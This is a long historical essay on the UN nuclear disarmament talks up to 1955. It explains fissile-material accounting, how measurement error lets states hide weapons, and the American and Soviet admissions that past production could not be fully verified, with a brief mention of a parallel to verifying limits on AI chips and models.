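# Unaccountable nuclear stockpiles, the 1955 disarmament talks and the parallel with AI

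## Fissile material and the disarmament talks before 1955

From 1946 to 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and a few other governments negotiated at the United Nations over how to abolish nuclear weapons. Any agreement would have needed inspectors who could confirm that no state had kept weapons or enough material to build new ones. In 1955 the United States told the other negotiators that nobody could fully account for existing nuclear material any longer, and within months it suspended support for its own earlier disarmament proposals. The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because specialised chips, copies of trained models and technical knowledge also accumulate, and inspectors may be unable to verify a limit on them that they could have verified a few years earlier.

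### How states make the material, and why they can hide it

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. When a neutron splits an atom of either, the atom gives off energy and releases two or three more neutrons, which split further atoms. If enough of the material is packed tightly together, this chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. Any industrial country can obtain most of the other parts of a bomb, such as explosives, electronics and a casing, but fissile material is hard to obtain, so nearly every scheme for controlling nuclear weapons has focused on controlling this material.

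Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to around 90 per cent for weapons. The two kinds behave alike chemically and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, so a plant has to use that small difference to separate them gradually, over many steps. The American plants of the 1940s and 1950s pumped a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules passed through each one very slightly faster. These plants were among the largest buildings in the world and used a great deal of electricity.

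Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 over several days. Operators then take the fuel out, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, separating them is much easier than separating two isotopes of uranium, but the used fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind thick shielding.

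A nuclear bomb needs only a small amount of fissile material. The Hiroshima bomb, a crude design, held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, a ball roughly nine centimetres across. Later designs need less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as its working figure for a first bomb, including losses in manufacture.

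A finished weapon in storage emits very little radiation that an inspector could detect. Uranium-235 has a half-life of some 700 million years, so few of its atoms decay in any second. Most of what they emit is alpha radiation, which a sheet of paper stops, along with weak gamma rays that the uranium itself and a few millimetres of lead absorb. Plutonium is easier to detect because one of its isotopes releases neutrons spontaneously. A weapon with a few kilograms of plutonium emits perhaps 400,000 neutrons a second, but a hundred metres away they have spread out so much that only about three a second cross each square metre, compared with about a hundred from cosmic rays. A good detector might pick up an unshielded plutonium weapon from across a yard, but it would have difficulty detecting a shielded uranium weapon in the next room. Neither could be detected from an aircraft overhead.

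Production plants are hard to hide because they are huge, draw power or give off heat, and employ thousands of people. So the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) began its technical chapters on control with the production of nuclear fuels. An inspector inside a plant can measure its output. Once the material has been moved to a bunker, the inspector has to rely on the plant's records, which become a less reliable guide as total production grows.

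### The plans of 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United States' plan to that commission, which the General Assembly had created in January. The Philippine delegate Serrano later summarised the plan in the United Nations' *First Committee, 687th Meeting* (1954). An international authority would have held all fissile material in trust from the moment the ore was mined. It would have run every plant that handled dangerous quantities, licensed the less dangerous plants and inspected freely for secret work, with no government able to veto an inspection. Control would have been introduced in stages, and the ban on making and using atomic weapons would have taken effect only once the whole system was working, with existing stocks going to peaceful uses. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban the weapons and destroy the stocks at once, then agree on control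 machinery later. In 1947 it amended this to a ban and a control system that would start simultaneously. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the first Soviet proposal, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no means of knowing whether anybody else was building them. The commission reported an impasse in May 1948 (Nogee, *The diplomacy of disarmament*, 1960).

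### What the delay cost

Nuclear stockpiles grew while the disarmament talks went on. Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 11 American weapons in 1946 and 369 in 1950. The US government's declassified count is lower, at 9 and 299, and reaches 2,422 for 1955. The Soviet Union had none in 1946, since it first tested a bomb in August 1949. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, by Norris and Kristensen, puts the Soviet stockpile at about 5 weapons in 1950 and 200 in 1955. These Soviet figures are outside estimates and only approximate. The American figures are firmer, though two respectable counts for 1950 still differ by 70 weapons. Both show the same trend. In 1946 an inspectorate would have had to find one country's handful of bombs and audit a single production complex that was barely two years old. By 1955 it would have had to find thousands of weapons in two large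 countries, and a few in Britain, which first tested a bomb in 1952.

The hydrogen bomb then made a mistake more dangerous. In such a weapon, a fission bomb triggers the fusion of hydrogen atoms. The fusion stage can be made larger without a matching increase in fissile material, which is why Nogee could write of destructive power with no theoretical upper limit. The United States exploded its first such device in November 1952. The Soviet Union followed nine months later with one that drew part of its force from fusion, and it tested a full two-stage bomb in November 1955. An American test at Bikini atoll in March 1954 released energy equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima explosion.

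A state that hid ten bombs of the 1945 type could have destroyed ten cities, or large parts of them. Ten bombs of the Bikini type could have wrecked a medium-sized country, even without the fallout. Inspection was therefore getting harder, because the amount of material that a disarmed state could safely leave unaccounted for was shrinking while the total to be accounted for grew several hundredfold.

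### The Disarmament Commission and its Subcommittee

The United Nations had set up separate commissions for atomic energy and conventional forces, and by mid-1948 neither was making progress. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly replaced them with a single Disarmament Commission of twelve members. The new commission did no better, and according to Nogee it met only once between the Assembly's 1952 and 1953 sessions.

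In November 1953 the Assembly suggested that the "Powers principally involved" look for a solution in private. The Soviet Union abstained, which was encouraging because it had voted against every Assembly resolution on disarmament since 1946. In April 1954 the Commission set up a Subcommittee of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada had earned a place in the atomic talks of the 1940s because its scientists and uranium had contributed to the wartime bomb. The Subcommittee held five rounds of talks between May 1954 and September 1957, and most of the bargaining over nuclear weapons in those years took place there.

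The first round, in London, consisted of 19 meetings between 13 May and 22 June 1954. On 25 May the United States submitted a working paper, which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* identifies as a proposal for international control organs and their powers. The proposal would have allowed inspectors to cut off an offending country's supply of fissile material and, if necessary, close the factories that used it. The American delegate James Wadsworth complained afterwards that his Soviet counterpart, Yakov Malik, never got past the paper's first paragraph. Andrei Vyshinsky, who led the Soviet delegation at the General Assembly, answered that objecting to a proposal is not the same as refusing to discuss it.

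### The Anglo-French plan of 11 June 1954

Britain and France tried to get around the dispute over sequence by dividing the programme into stages and making each stage depend on the inspectors' readiness. Selwyn Lloyd, the minister of state who had represented Britain in the Subcommittee, described the result to the House of Commons on 28 June (Hansard, 1954).

In the first phase the control organ would be set up and staffed, but no state would disarm yet. In the second, states would make half of the agreed cuts in conventional forces and stop manufacturing nuclear weapons. In the third, they would make the other half of the conventional cuts and eliminate nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The control organ would decide when to move from one phase to the next. Before any of this, states had to reach one agreement on which weapons to ban and how far to cut the rest, and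 another on what the inspectors could do. Until nuclear weapons were eliminated, states would regard themselves as barred from using them except in defence against aggression.

This was comprehensive disarmament, a single staged programme that would cut conventional forces and end with the elimination of nuclear weapons. Lloyd treated comprehensiveness as a point of principle, but there was also a military reason for it. The Western governments relied on nuclear weapons to offset much larger Soviet armies, and did not want to give up those weapons while the armies stayed in the field. The Labour member Christopher Mayhew proposed a separate ban on test explosions, arguing that it would be unusually easy to enforce because nobody could keep a test secret. Lloyd called the proposal a matter of detail and doubted that it would stop other kinds of experiments.

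Malik rejected the plan on the day he received it. Because it made an exception for self-defence, he accused its sponsors of wanting to legalise the use of atomic weapons. His government first wanted an immediate, unsupervised ban on use. A total prohibition and a one-third cut in the forces of the five permanent members of the Security Council would follow, taking effect when the control organ was "established". Lloyd concluded that by "established" Malik meant the start of negotiations about the organ's powers. On that reading, the Americans would have had to give up their bombs before any inspectors were appointed.

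### Vyshinsky's acceptance, 30 September 1954

The Soviet position changed three months later, when Vyshinsky told the General Assembly on 30 September that his government would take the Anglo-French proposals as the basis for a disarmament treaty. He also tabled a draft resolution to that effect. In October Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that this gave "hope of progress" (Hansard, 1954).

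The Soviet draft had two stages, each lasting six months or a year. In the first, states would make half of their cuts in forces, arms and military budgets, measured from the levels of 31 December 1953. A temporary commission under the Security Council would supervise them. In the second, states would make the remaining cuts, nuclear weapons would become illegal, all atomic material would go to peaceful uses, and a permanent control organ would start work.

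Wadsworth found only one clear concession in this. Moscow now accepted that half of the conventional cuts could come before any action against nuclear weapons. Importantly, this removed the old demand that the West give up its main advantage at the outset. The two sides were still far apart, however. The Canadian delegate Paul Martin described the difficulties in the United Nations' *First Committee, 688th Meeting* (1954). As he read the draft, the temporary commission would do little more than receive figures governments chose to send it. The permanent organ would begin to form only when the nuclear ban came into force, and Vyshinsky himself thought that setting it up might take six months or a year. The Anglo-French plan, by contrast, required inspectors to be in place before any country gave up anything.

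They also disagreed over what an inspector could do about a violation. Under the Soviet draft, the control organ would report it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members each had a veto. Vyshinsky had a respectable legal argument for this. The UN Charter gives the Security Council the job of deciding what threatens the peace, and a control organ that could punish states by itself would be a second Security Council. But the states most worth inspecting were the ones with the veto. It was also unclear which sites inspectors could enter. Vyshinsky had remarked that some Soviet button factories made munitions during the war, and Wadsworth replied that inspectors would then have to visit button factories, or any government could evade inspection by putting a button factory sign on a munitions plant.

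It is hard to say how sincere Moscow was. Martin noticed that the offer arrived just as Western European governments were debating their common defence, and suspected that the Kremlin was aiming it at them. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, write that Soviet policy in the decade from 1954 may have reflected real fear of nuclear war, or may have been a conciliatory pose to lower tension without admitting inspectors. They did not think the evidence could settle which. According to the press report *U.N. Approves New Talks On Disarmament*, Vyshinsky said in November that "a big step has been taken", and agreed that his proposals differed from the Anglo-French ones in a number of respects. On 4 November the General Assembly voted unanimously for the talks to go on.

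Almost all of this argument was about when the inspectors would arrive and whom they would answer to. But the last phase of the Anglo-French plan required them to establish that every state had surrendered every weapon, and Lloyd gave no method for doing so when he described the plan to the Commons. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour member who had worked on disarmament since the 1920s, had asked him in June whether he and his advisers were satisfied that abolition was technically practicable. Lloyd agreed that the previous seven years had made a ban "very much more difficult" to enforce than it would have been under the Baruch plan. He did not say whether enforcement was still possible, but he added that his government was willing to write the proposals into a treaty.

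## Why past production becomes harder to account for as stockpiles grow

Inspectors under a plan like Lloyd's would have begun by asking each government how much fissile material it had ever made, how much it had used up and where the rest was. They could have weighed whatever the government showed them, but to learn whether it had shown them everything, they would have needed their own estimate of its past production, which they could have got only from the history of the plants.

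### Reconstructing what a plant made

The calculation is simplest for plutonium. A production reactor makes about one gram of it for every megawatt-day of heat, according to *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993), a study of how to check what states declare. A reactor that ran at 250 megawatts for 300 days would have made about 75 kilograms, enough for a dozen Nagasaki bombs. The inspector starts with the operators' log of the reactor's power and checks it against other records. The cooling water carries away the heat, so its flow and rise in temperature give a second figure for the power. Records of uranium purchases, of the factory that made the fuel and of how long each load stayed in the reactor give a third. The chemical plant that dissolved the used fuel should also have recorded how much went in and how much plutonium came out.

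To check past production of enriched uranium, an inspector compares the uranium-235 that entered the plant with the uranium-235 that left it. Natural uranium enters as feed and leaves as either enriched product or depleted waste, called tails, and the amounts of uranium-235 going in and coming out must match. But very different products can leave the same waste. In Fetter's example, 1,000 kilograms of tails might be left over from making 5.5 kilograms of weapons uranium or 220 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel. The plant's electricity use may not show which was made either, because a state can claim to have made whatever amount of reactor fuel would have taken the same feed and separating effort. The inspector therefore also needs the plant's logs, which show how the operators ran it and what they withdrew.

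A state could also hide the tails. At Fetter's ratio, producing 500 kilograms of weapons uranium, enough for roughly twenty bombs, would leave about 90 tonnes of tails, which would fit into about ten of the large steel tanks that American plants use. Hiding a tenth of a big programme's tails would take much more work.

Fetter wanted to check operating records against physical evidence. Graphite and steel inside a reactor absorb stray neutrons and form radioactive atoms that last for centuries, so a sample shows roughly how many neutrons passed through it, and therefore how much plutonium the reactor could have made. He thought an inspector with genuine operating records could estimate output to within about 10 per cent this way, while operators typically know their own output to within several per cent. However, some reactors used their spare neutrons to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used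 in weapons, and an inspector cannot tell from the graphite or steel which product the operators chose. Fetter was still proposing a full-scale trial almost forty years after the London talks, so inspectors in 1955 would have depended mostly on paper records.

### Where the error comes from

Even an honest government's accounts would not balance, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and vessels, and some leaves in waste that operators can measure only roughly. Nobody can tell from the accounts whether a missing kilogram was lost in waste or removed by somebody.

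*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) gives a rough figure for the measurement error. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, led the study, which used only public information. One contributor, the chemical engineer James Boyd, thought that operators of plants processing uranium for explosives could measure what went in and what came out to within a few per cent. Melman added that access to secret technical data might allow much better precision. But Boyd's figure applies to measurements taken while a plant is running. An inspector estimating production in the 1940s would have to rely on readings from instruments that had since been scrapped. The wartime builders of those plants were in a hurry to make bombs and had no reason to prepare for a foreign audit.

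Some of these errors matter less as production grows. If a plant weighs a thousand batches and each weighing is wrong by around 5 per cent at random, the high and low readings nearly cancel, and the total is off by less than 0.2 per cent. But a meter that always reads 5 per cent low leaves the total 5 per cent low, however many batches it measures. Because of consistent errors like this one, and losses that recur in every batch, the uncertainty grows in proportion to the total.

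When records are missing, inspectors have to estimate past production, and Melman's study shows how hard that can be even when nobody is cheating. Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein tried to work out the past output of a factory in the American Midwest, which made a precision motor-driven product, from the inputs it had used. The managers co-operated fully, but the error could still have been too large for checking a declared stockpile. One reason was that the workers had become steadily more productive, so the present ratio of inputs to output was a poor guide to earlier years. Derman and Klein also noted that their method would probably miss a theft if the thief had always taken the same share, because the theft would already be built into the ratio.

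A government that wants to deceive can also falsify its records. Fetter thought it would be difficult to invent a complete and consistent operating history, but that people who knew the plant intimately could do it. Testing the age of paper and ink can help expose a recent forgery, but not a false figure written down at the time.

### From a percentage to a number of weapons

Melman noted that various writers had seen the danger in combining a small percentage with a large output. A simple formula expresses the worry. Let S be a state's past production in kilograms, and m the kilograms of fissile material in one weapon. Let e be the accounting error, the share of past production that inspectors cannot confirm or rule out from records and measurements. The number of weapons the state could hide within that error is

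H = eS/m

Suppose that the parties to a ban would find 20 hidden weapons intolerable, that each weapon takes 5 kilograms of plutonium, and that the accounting error is 5 per cent. The limit is then S = 20 × 5 / 0.05, or 2,000 kilograms. That is enough material for 400 weapons, and 5 per cent of 400 is 20. The limit depends heavily on e:

| Accounting error | Past production that leaves room for 20 hidden weapons | The same amount in weapons |
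|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 kg | 200 |
| 5% | 2,000 kg | 400 |
| 2% | 5,000 kg | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 kg | 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 kg | 4,000 |

Halving the error doubles the amount of production that inspectors can account for. By the declassified count, the American stockpile doubled about every 20 months between 1950 and 1955, so halving the error would have gained inspectors only about 20 months.

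Improvements in weapon design could increase H without any new production. If designers learned to build a bomb with half as much plutonium, m would halve and H would double. Uranium weapons need a larger m, so for a state that has made both materials, H must be calculated separately for each and the results added together.

H is an upper bound, calculated as if all the missing material were hidden in usable form. Much of it may be in waste tanks, or may never have been produced if the logs are wrong. A state with an H of 20 may have hidden nothing. But inspectors cannot tell whether it has, and a government about to scrap its last bomb has to consider the worst case.

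### The arsenals of 1955

S/m is past production expressed in weapons, so the size of each arsenal gives a rough estimate of it for 1955. With an accounting error of 5 per cent, the United States could have hidden about 121 weapons from a stockpile of 2,422. The Soviet Union, which had 200 weapons by outside estimates, could have hidden about 10. By the standard of 20 hidden weapons, inspectors could still have accounted for Soviet production in 1955, but American production was already six times the limit.

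Both results are probably too low, because counting only the arsenal leaves out material that a state has used in tests or not yet made into weapons. The error was probably also larger for the Soviet Union, a closed society whose plants Western governments knew little about. If that error were 25 per cent, the Soviet figure would be 50.

The asymmetry exists because the larger producer has more material within its margin of error, however honest it is. Under complete abolition, the Soviet government would have had to accept that the Americans might have kept a hundred bombs or more, while the American government would have worried about a much smaller number. On these numbers alone, the Soviet government would have had the stronger reason to demand strict inspection, but its delegates were the ones resisting it, as the dispute over Vyshinsky's draft had shown.

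### Why hidden weapons matter most at zero

If two countries each keep 1,000 declared weapons, and one of them has secretly kept another 20, little changes, because the other can still retaliate with 1,000. If both have agreed to keep none, the same 20 weapons are a monopoly. Their owner could threaten the other country's cities, and that country would have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

An accounting error that is harmless under one treaty can therefore be unacceptable under another. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, used this argument later in 1955 to defend keeping part of the arsenal. Melman made the same point in a footnote, writing that the political meaning of any percentage depends on how far disarmament has gone. He concluded that the problem of checking a declared stock of past production through materials accounting "remains substantially unsolved". He thought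 early agreements might control new production while letting states keep and register the weapons they had. He was still optimistic about inspection in general because he thought the gains from ending the arms race were worth some risk of evasion.

### When a ban can no longer be checked

The formula implies that if the parties will tolerate fewer than T hidden weapons, inspectors can verify abolition only while past production is below mT/e. Once past production exceeds that figure, the state has reached an irreversibility point, after which inspectors can no longer verify a ban or limit with the confidence the parties require.

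Physics and engineering largely determine m and e, but governments choose T, the number of hidden weapons they will tolerate, and their choice can move the irreversibility point by years. Suppose the American stockpile grew at a steady rate between 1950 and 1955, with an accounting error of 5 per cent. With a tolerance of 20 weapons, the United States would have reached the point in 1951. With a tolerance of 100, it would have reached it in about 1955, and with a tolerance of five, it would already have passed it in 1950. A government can also bring the point forward by announcing that it will tolerate fewer hidden weapons, even if nothing changes at the plants.

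"Irreversibility" is a slightly strong word, because a better method of measurement lowers e and can make a stockpile possible to account for again, as Fetter hoped. But e can also rise after production stops, as records go missing and the people who ran the plants die.

### What American officials knew before 1955

The State Department had confronted the problem almost three years before the London talks of 1955, when it set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament in the spring of 1952. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, led the panel, and McGeorge Bundy was its executive secretary. In *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, Bundy (1952) enclosed the minutes of a meeting on 19–21 June that Dulles, a panel member, had missed. He warned Dulles that writing up the discussion had made it look more definite than it was. The panel had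 not tried to reach conclusions, so the minutes are better evidence of what well-informed people were considering than of what they had decided.

According to the minutes, no inspection after the event could establish the exact number of Soviet bombs. Accuracy "within perhaps 10%" was not impossible, but it would still leave room to conceal some material. Panel members did not think this ruled out disarmament. Five years earlier, according to the minutes, the prospect of four or five undetected bombs, or perhaps a dozen, would have convinced people that no scheme could work, because they believed that two or three might decide a war. By 1952 no responsible American military leader thought so. Hidden bombs numbering in single figures, and perhaps in two figures, were "enormously destructive irritants" that could not win a war by themselves. A state would gain little from hiding so few, and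 it would risk retaliation and general condemnation if caught.

In the formula's terms, the panel had accepted an e of 10 per cent and dealt with it by raising T. The aim was to stop any country from secretly arming itself for a successful surprise attack, so the inspectors could overlook anything smaller. Two technical experts told the panel that a few hundred observers could do this in the Soviet Union if they had the right to go anywhere when they could show cause, to visit declared arms plants at any time, and to get answers from the managers. The estimate assumed that a much larger and more rigorous survey of Soviet industry had already taken place, and that survey would have had to deal with past production.

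The experts also expected the Russians to insist on tighter inspection than the Americans would, because the Russians would be more afraid of gaps in the system. They had good reason to fear gaps, since the United States led in production.

The panel's tolerance for hidden bombs left little time before the American stockpile grew too large. With a 10 per cent error, the number of hidden bombs stays in two figures only while the stockpile is below about 1,000. If American production grew steadily, the United States passed that total in 1953, while the Soviet Union was still far below it in 1955. The hydrogen bomb undermined the panel's reasoning for both countries, because fifty bombs of the kind tested at Bikini in 1954 could hardly be described as irritants. The first American hydrogen device exploded less than five months after the June meeting.

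Some participants also told the panel that if the United States gave up its bombs, the country's enormous industry would still deter an attack, because it would almost certainly give the United States a major advantage in a race to rebuild from nothing. That would have made abolition less frightening for Americans. The argument was supposed to make errors in accounting for past production tolerable, but it works only if the other side has hidden too few bombs to destroy the factories first, so the errors would still have to be small.

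The panel's final report, delivered in January 1953, urged the government to be franker with the public about the arms race and to disengage from the disarmament discussions at the United Nations. The Eisenhower administration took office days later, and the State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* lists the report alongside records of five National Security Council meetings between February and May. In December Robert Bowie, the head of the State Department's planning staff, described what a complete system of control would need in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)* (1953). He divided the task into supervising production, storage and use, and included the risk that a state would make material secretly outside its known plants. Supervising storage would require knowing how much material there was to store.

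At the beginning of 1955 the United States still said publicly that it wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, but officials were discussing whether to stop calling for this. According to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955*, the participants considered the argument that, since nobody could account fully for past production, continuing to call for elimination would endanger "the free nations". One suggestion was to support reducing the number of nuclear weapons instead. General Herbert Loper, who handled atomic energy for the Defense Department, thought that existing government working papers could be the basis for a new disarmament plan. Another participant, Wilson, remarked that arms races had usually led to war. The Subcommittee's next round of talks opened in London seven weeks later.

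## The London talks and the Soviet admission of 10 May 1955

### Washington's instructions

On 10 February 1955, two weeks before the talks opened, the National Security Council settled what the American delegation should say in London. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told the meeting that he had been willing to abolish nuclear weapons even if conventional forces stayed as they were. He said that before these weapons existed, the United States had been so much stronger industrially than any rival that it could be reasonably sure of surviving a war. He would still make that trade "right this minute", but he no longer believed anybody could devise a foolproof way to abolish the weapons and keep them abolished. He therefore returned to the earlier American position that nuclear and conventional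 forces had to be cut together.

The Council decided that the delegation should keep supporting current American positions, including the UN control plan that had grown out of Baruch's. But it asked for "adjustments in emphasis to take account of presently-accumulated stockpiles", and it wanted the delegates to say nothing that would hinder later proposals. The delegates could therefore mention the accounting problem in London while still sponsoring the goal it put in doubt.

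Expectations were low. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, predicted that the meeting would be largely a "cold war exercise", useful mainly for finding out whether Vyshinsky's offer of the previous September had meant anything. The Council also recommended that one person review disarmament policy full time, and on 19 March Eisenhower gave the job to Stassen. The American delegates therefore spent much of the spring defending a policy that their government was reconsidering.

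The Defense Department also had a reservation about when inspectors should reach the nuclear plants. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, February 9, 1955* (1955), General Loper said the department wanted to start with less sensitive things and inspect nuclear production at a later stage. Bowie had pointed out at a January meeting, also recorded by the State Department, that nuclear inspection was becoming less feasible as inventories grew. If production continued during the earlier stages, Loper's sequence would have left inspectors with more material to trace when they arrived.

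### Moscow goes back on its offer, then returns to it

On 18 February, ten days after Nikolai Bulganin replaced Georgy Malenkov as Soviet premier, the Soviet news agency TASS published a statement calling for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, a freeze on conventional forces and military budgets at their 1 January 1955 levels, and a world disarmament conference. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes this as the old Soviet position, virtually unchanged. The freeze date was awkward for the West because the Western allies had agreed only in October 1954 that West Germany, which had no army, should raise one.

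The Subcommittee met in London on 25 February. The United Nations' *Sub-Committee on Disarmament Opening meeting* (2019), a catalogue entry for film of the occasion, lists Lodge, Jules Moch of France, Andrei Gromyko of the Soviet Union and Anthony Nutting, the British minister who opened the proceedings. The delegates negotiated in private, but they knew the verbatim record would eventually become public, so they were also speaking to a later audience. Gromyko began by insisting that the TASS statement have priority.

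On 8 March the Western governments put forward a more detailed version of the phased plan of June 1954. Three days later a statement by Gromyko appeared to accept that plan again as a basis for negotiation, and on 18 March he tabled a Soviet draft that resembled the Western one in many ways. Clemens and Griffiths think the area of agreement was potentially wider than at any time since 1945. Both drafts called for a freeze, then cuts to conventional forces in two stages. Both would end the production of nuclear weapons around the middle of the programme, the Western draft at the end of the first stage and the Soviet draft at the start of the second. Both would also turn existing stocks of nuclear material over to peaceful uses, which assumed that inspectors could find out how much material there was.

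The two sides still disagreed about troop numbers. Moscow wanted its flat one-third cut, while the Western governments wanted fixed ceilings of between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The Soviet Union had about 5.8 million men under arms in 1955, according to the figure Nikita Khrushchev published in 1960, and the United States had about 2.9 million. A one-third cut would have left nearly 4 million Soviet soldiers facing fewer than 2 million Americans. The ceilings would have removed the gap, and most of the soldiers sent home would have been Soviet.

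### The American statement on past production

In March, while these drafts were under discussion, the American delegation raised the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials". It said this put in doubt whether "presently foreseeable plans" could completely guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons.

American officials later cited the Soviet statement of 10 May to explain why their policy had to change, but the Americans had made their own statement at least 40 days earlier. At the January meeting in Washington, Loper had already spoken of "the impossibility of accounting fully for past production of fissionable materials", nearly the phrase the delegation used in London. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had gone further and said that one could never be sure nuclear armaments had been eliminated.

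The public version was milder than the private one. It replaced Loper's "impossibility" with a difficulty that raised doubt about whether plans then foreseeable could give a complete guarantee. A government could accept this and still favour abolition if it was willing to live with an incomplete guarantee or hoped for better methods. The Americans did not withdraw from the Western plan, whose last stage was still the total elimination of nuclear weapons. In April they joined their allies in tabling new papers on how to carry out the plan.

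Even so, the statement changed what the other delegations could assume. Since 1946 the Western governments had been telling the Soviet Union that a ban was worthless without inspection, usually implying that it would be worth having with it. Now the Soviet Union was saying that even inspectors who could go anywhere might not be enough.

### The Western offer of 19 April

The Western papers of April dealt with other obstacles. Nutting described them to the House of Commons in June (Hansard, 1955). One set out the aims of nuclear disarmament and the conversion of atomic energy to peaceful uses, and another expanded on the principles of international control. In a third, on 19 April, Britain and France offered a compromise on timing.

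The June 1954 plan called for eliminating nuclear weapons after all the conventional cuts, while Moscow wanted to eliminate them after half. Britain and France now proposed doing so after three-quarters of the cuts, provided that the five powers agreed on deep cuts in their forces and an effective system of control.

If Soviet forces were to fall from 5.8 million men to 1.5 million, they would still number about 3.65 million halfway through the cuts and about 2.6 million at three-quarters. By waiting for the later point, the Western powers would have faced about a million fewer Soviet soldiers when they started to scrap their nuclear weapons. The Western powers did not know the true Soviet figure at the time, but this kind of calculation lay behind the argument over sequence.

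The United States and Canada withheld their endorsement of the compromise until they had seen Moscow's answer, which Soviet historians later emphasized. For several weeks the answer was discouraging. According to Nutting, the Soviet representative maintained that the Western papers did not advance the work at all and met none of his government's objections on timing or the inspectors' powers. The United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955) lists the annexes to the Subcommittee's report, which include fourteen papers that come before the Soviet proposal of 10 May, ten from Western governments and four from the Soviet Union.

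### The proposal of 10 May

On 10 May, without warning, the Soviet delegation presented a new plan, and Moscow published it the same evening. It consisted of a political declaration, a two-stage disarmament programme and a statement about control.

The declaration listed the main disputes of the cold war and called for them to be settled soon. Moscow argued that this would create the conditions for a broad disarmament programme under international control. Among other things, it wanted foreign troops to leave Germany, a subject the Subcommittee had no authority to negotiate.

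The programme was to have two stages, one in 1956 and the other in 1957. States would first freeze their forces, and Moscow now accepted the Western view that 1954 rather than 1955 should be the base period. The five powers would then reduce their forces to the Western ceilings in two steps. A world disarmament conference in early 1956 would set limits for all other states and settle many details that the plan left open. The complete prohibition of nuclear weapons would begin once three-quarters of the conventional cuts were complete, as Britain and France had proposed three weeks earlier.

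During the first stage, the states that had nuclear weapons would also stop testing them. India had already proposed a moratorium on tests, but this was the first time a great power had proposed a ban. An international commission would supervise the ban and report to the General Assembly. Of all the parts of the plan, the ban depended least on inspecting factories because, as Mayhew had told the Commons a year before, large explosions are hard to keep secret. Eisenhower had said in February that he saw nothing to gain from banning thermonuclear tests separately from a wider disarmament agreement.

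Moscow also wanted every overseas military base closed by the end of 1957. This would have weakened NATO much more than the Soviet alliance, because American forces in Europe needed bases an ocean away from home, while the Soviet army could withdraw a few hundred kilometres and return by rail. Sir Percy Spender of Australia complained in December, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955), that closing the bases would destroy NATO and leave Soviet strength in Eastern Europe unimpaired.

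Moscow no longer demanded an unconditional ban on using nuclear weapons at the outset, but it allowed only a narrow exception. As Spender read the plan, a state could use them, even in self-defence, only if the Security Council decided to allow it. A permanent member that attacked its neighbour could veto that decision. The Security Council would also deal with any violation of the agreement, as under Vyshinsky's draft.

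Under the new control arrangements, inspectors would begin in the first stage by staffing posts at large ports, railway junctions, main motor highways and aerodromes, where they could watch for the concentrations of troops and equipment that would precede a surprise attack. A single control organ would operate throughout the programme, and its powers would expand as disarmament proceeded.

Clemens and Griffiths compare the two sides' positions point by point. The main changes, and the points on which Moscow did not move, were these:

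| Issue | Western position | Soviet position in March | Soviet proposal of 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces of the five powers | Fixed ceilings | A one-third cut for each | Western ceilings |
| Start of nuclear elimination | After all conventional cuts; Britain and France offered three-quarters in April | After half the cuts | After three-quarters |
| Control organ | One, with expanding powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | One, with expanding powers |
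| When inspectors must be in place | Before each stage begins | As each stage begins | Unchanged |
| Move to the next stage | When the control organ reports that it can proceed | On a fixed timetable | On a fixed timetable |
| Where inspectors may go | Wherever their duties require | Establishments specified as subject to control | Unchanged |

Moscow had accepted the Western position on how many soldiers each power could keep and had agreed with Britain and France on when to start eliminating nuclear weapons. Nearly all the remaining disagreements were about inspection. As the last row of the table shows, both sides used the words "unrestricted access" but disagreed about who would decide which places this covered. Under the Western draft, an inspector who suspected a button factory could ask to see it, whereas the Soviet draft allowed the inspector in only if the factory was on the list.

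### What the Soviet government admitted

The Soviet government made this admission in the third part of its proposal. It argued that because states did not trust one another, they would not open industrial and other facilities basic to their security to international inspectors. It said that an agreement that purported to give inspectors such access "would create a false sense of security". It also said that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading that control and for "organizing the clandestine manufacture of atomic and hydrogen weapons".

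Bulganin put it more bluntly the next day in a speech to the Warsaw conference, where the Soviet Union and its allies were founding their military pact: "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

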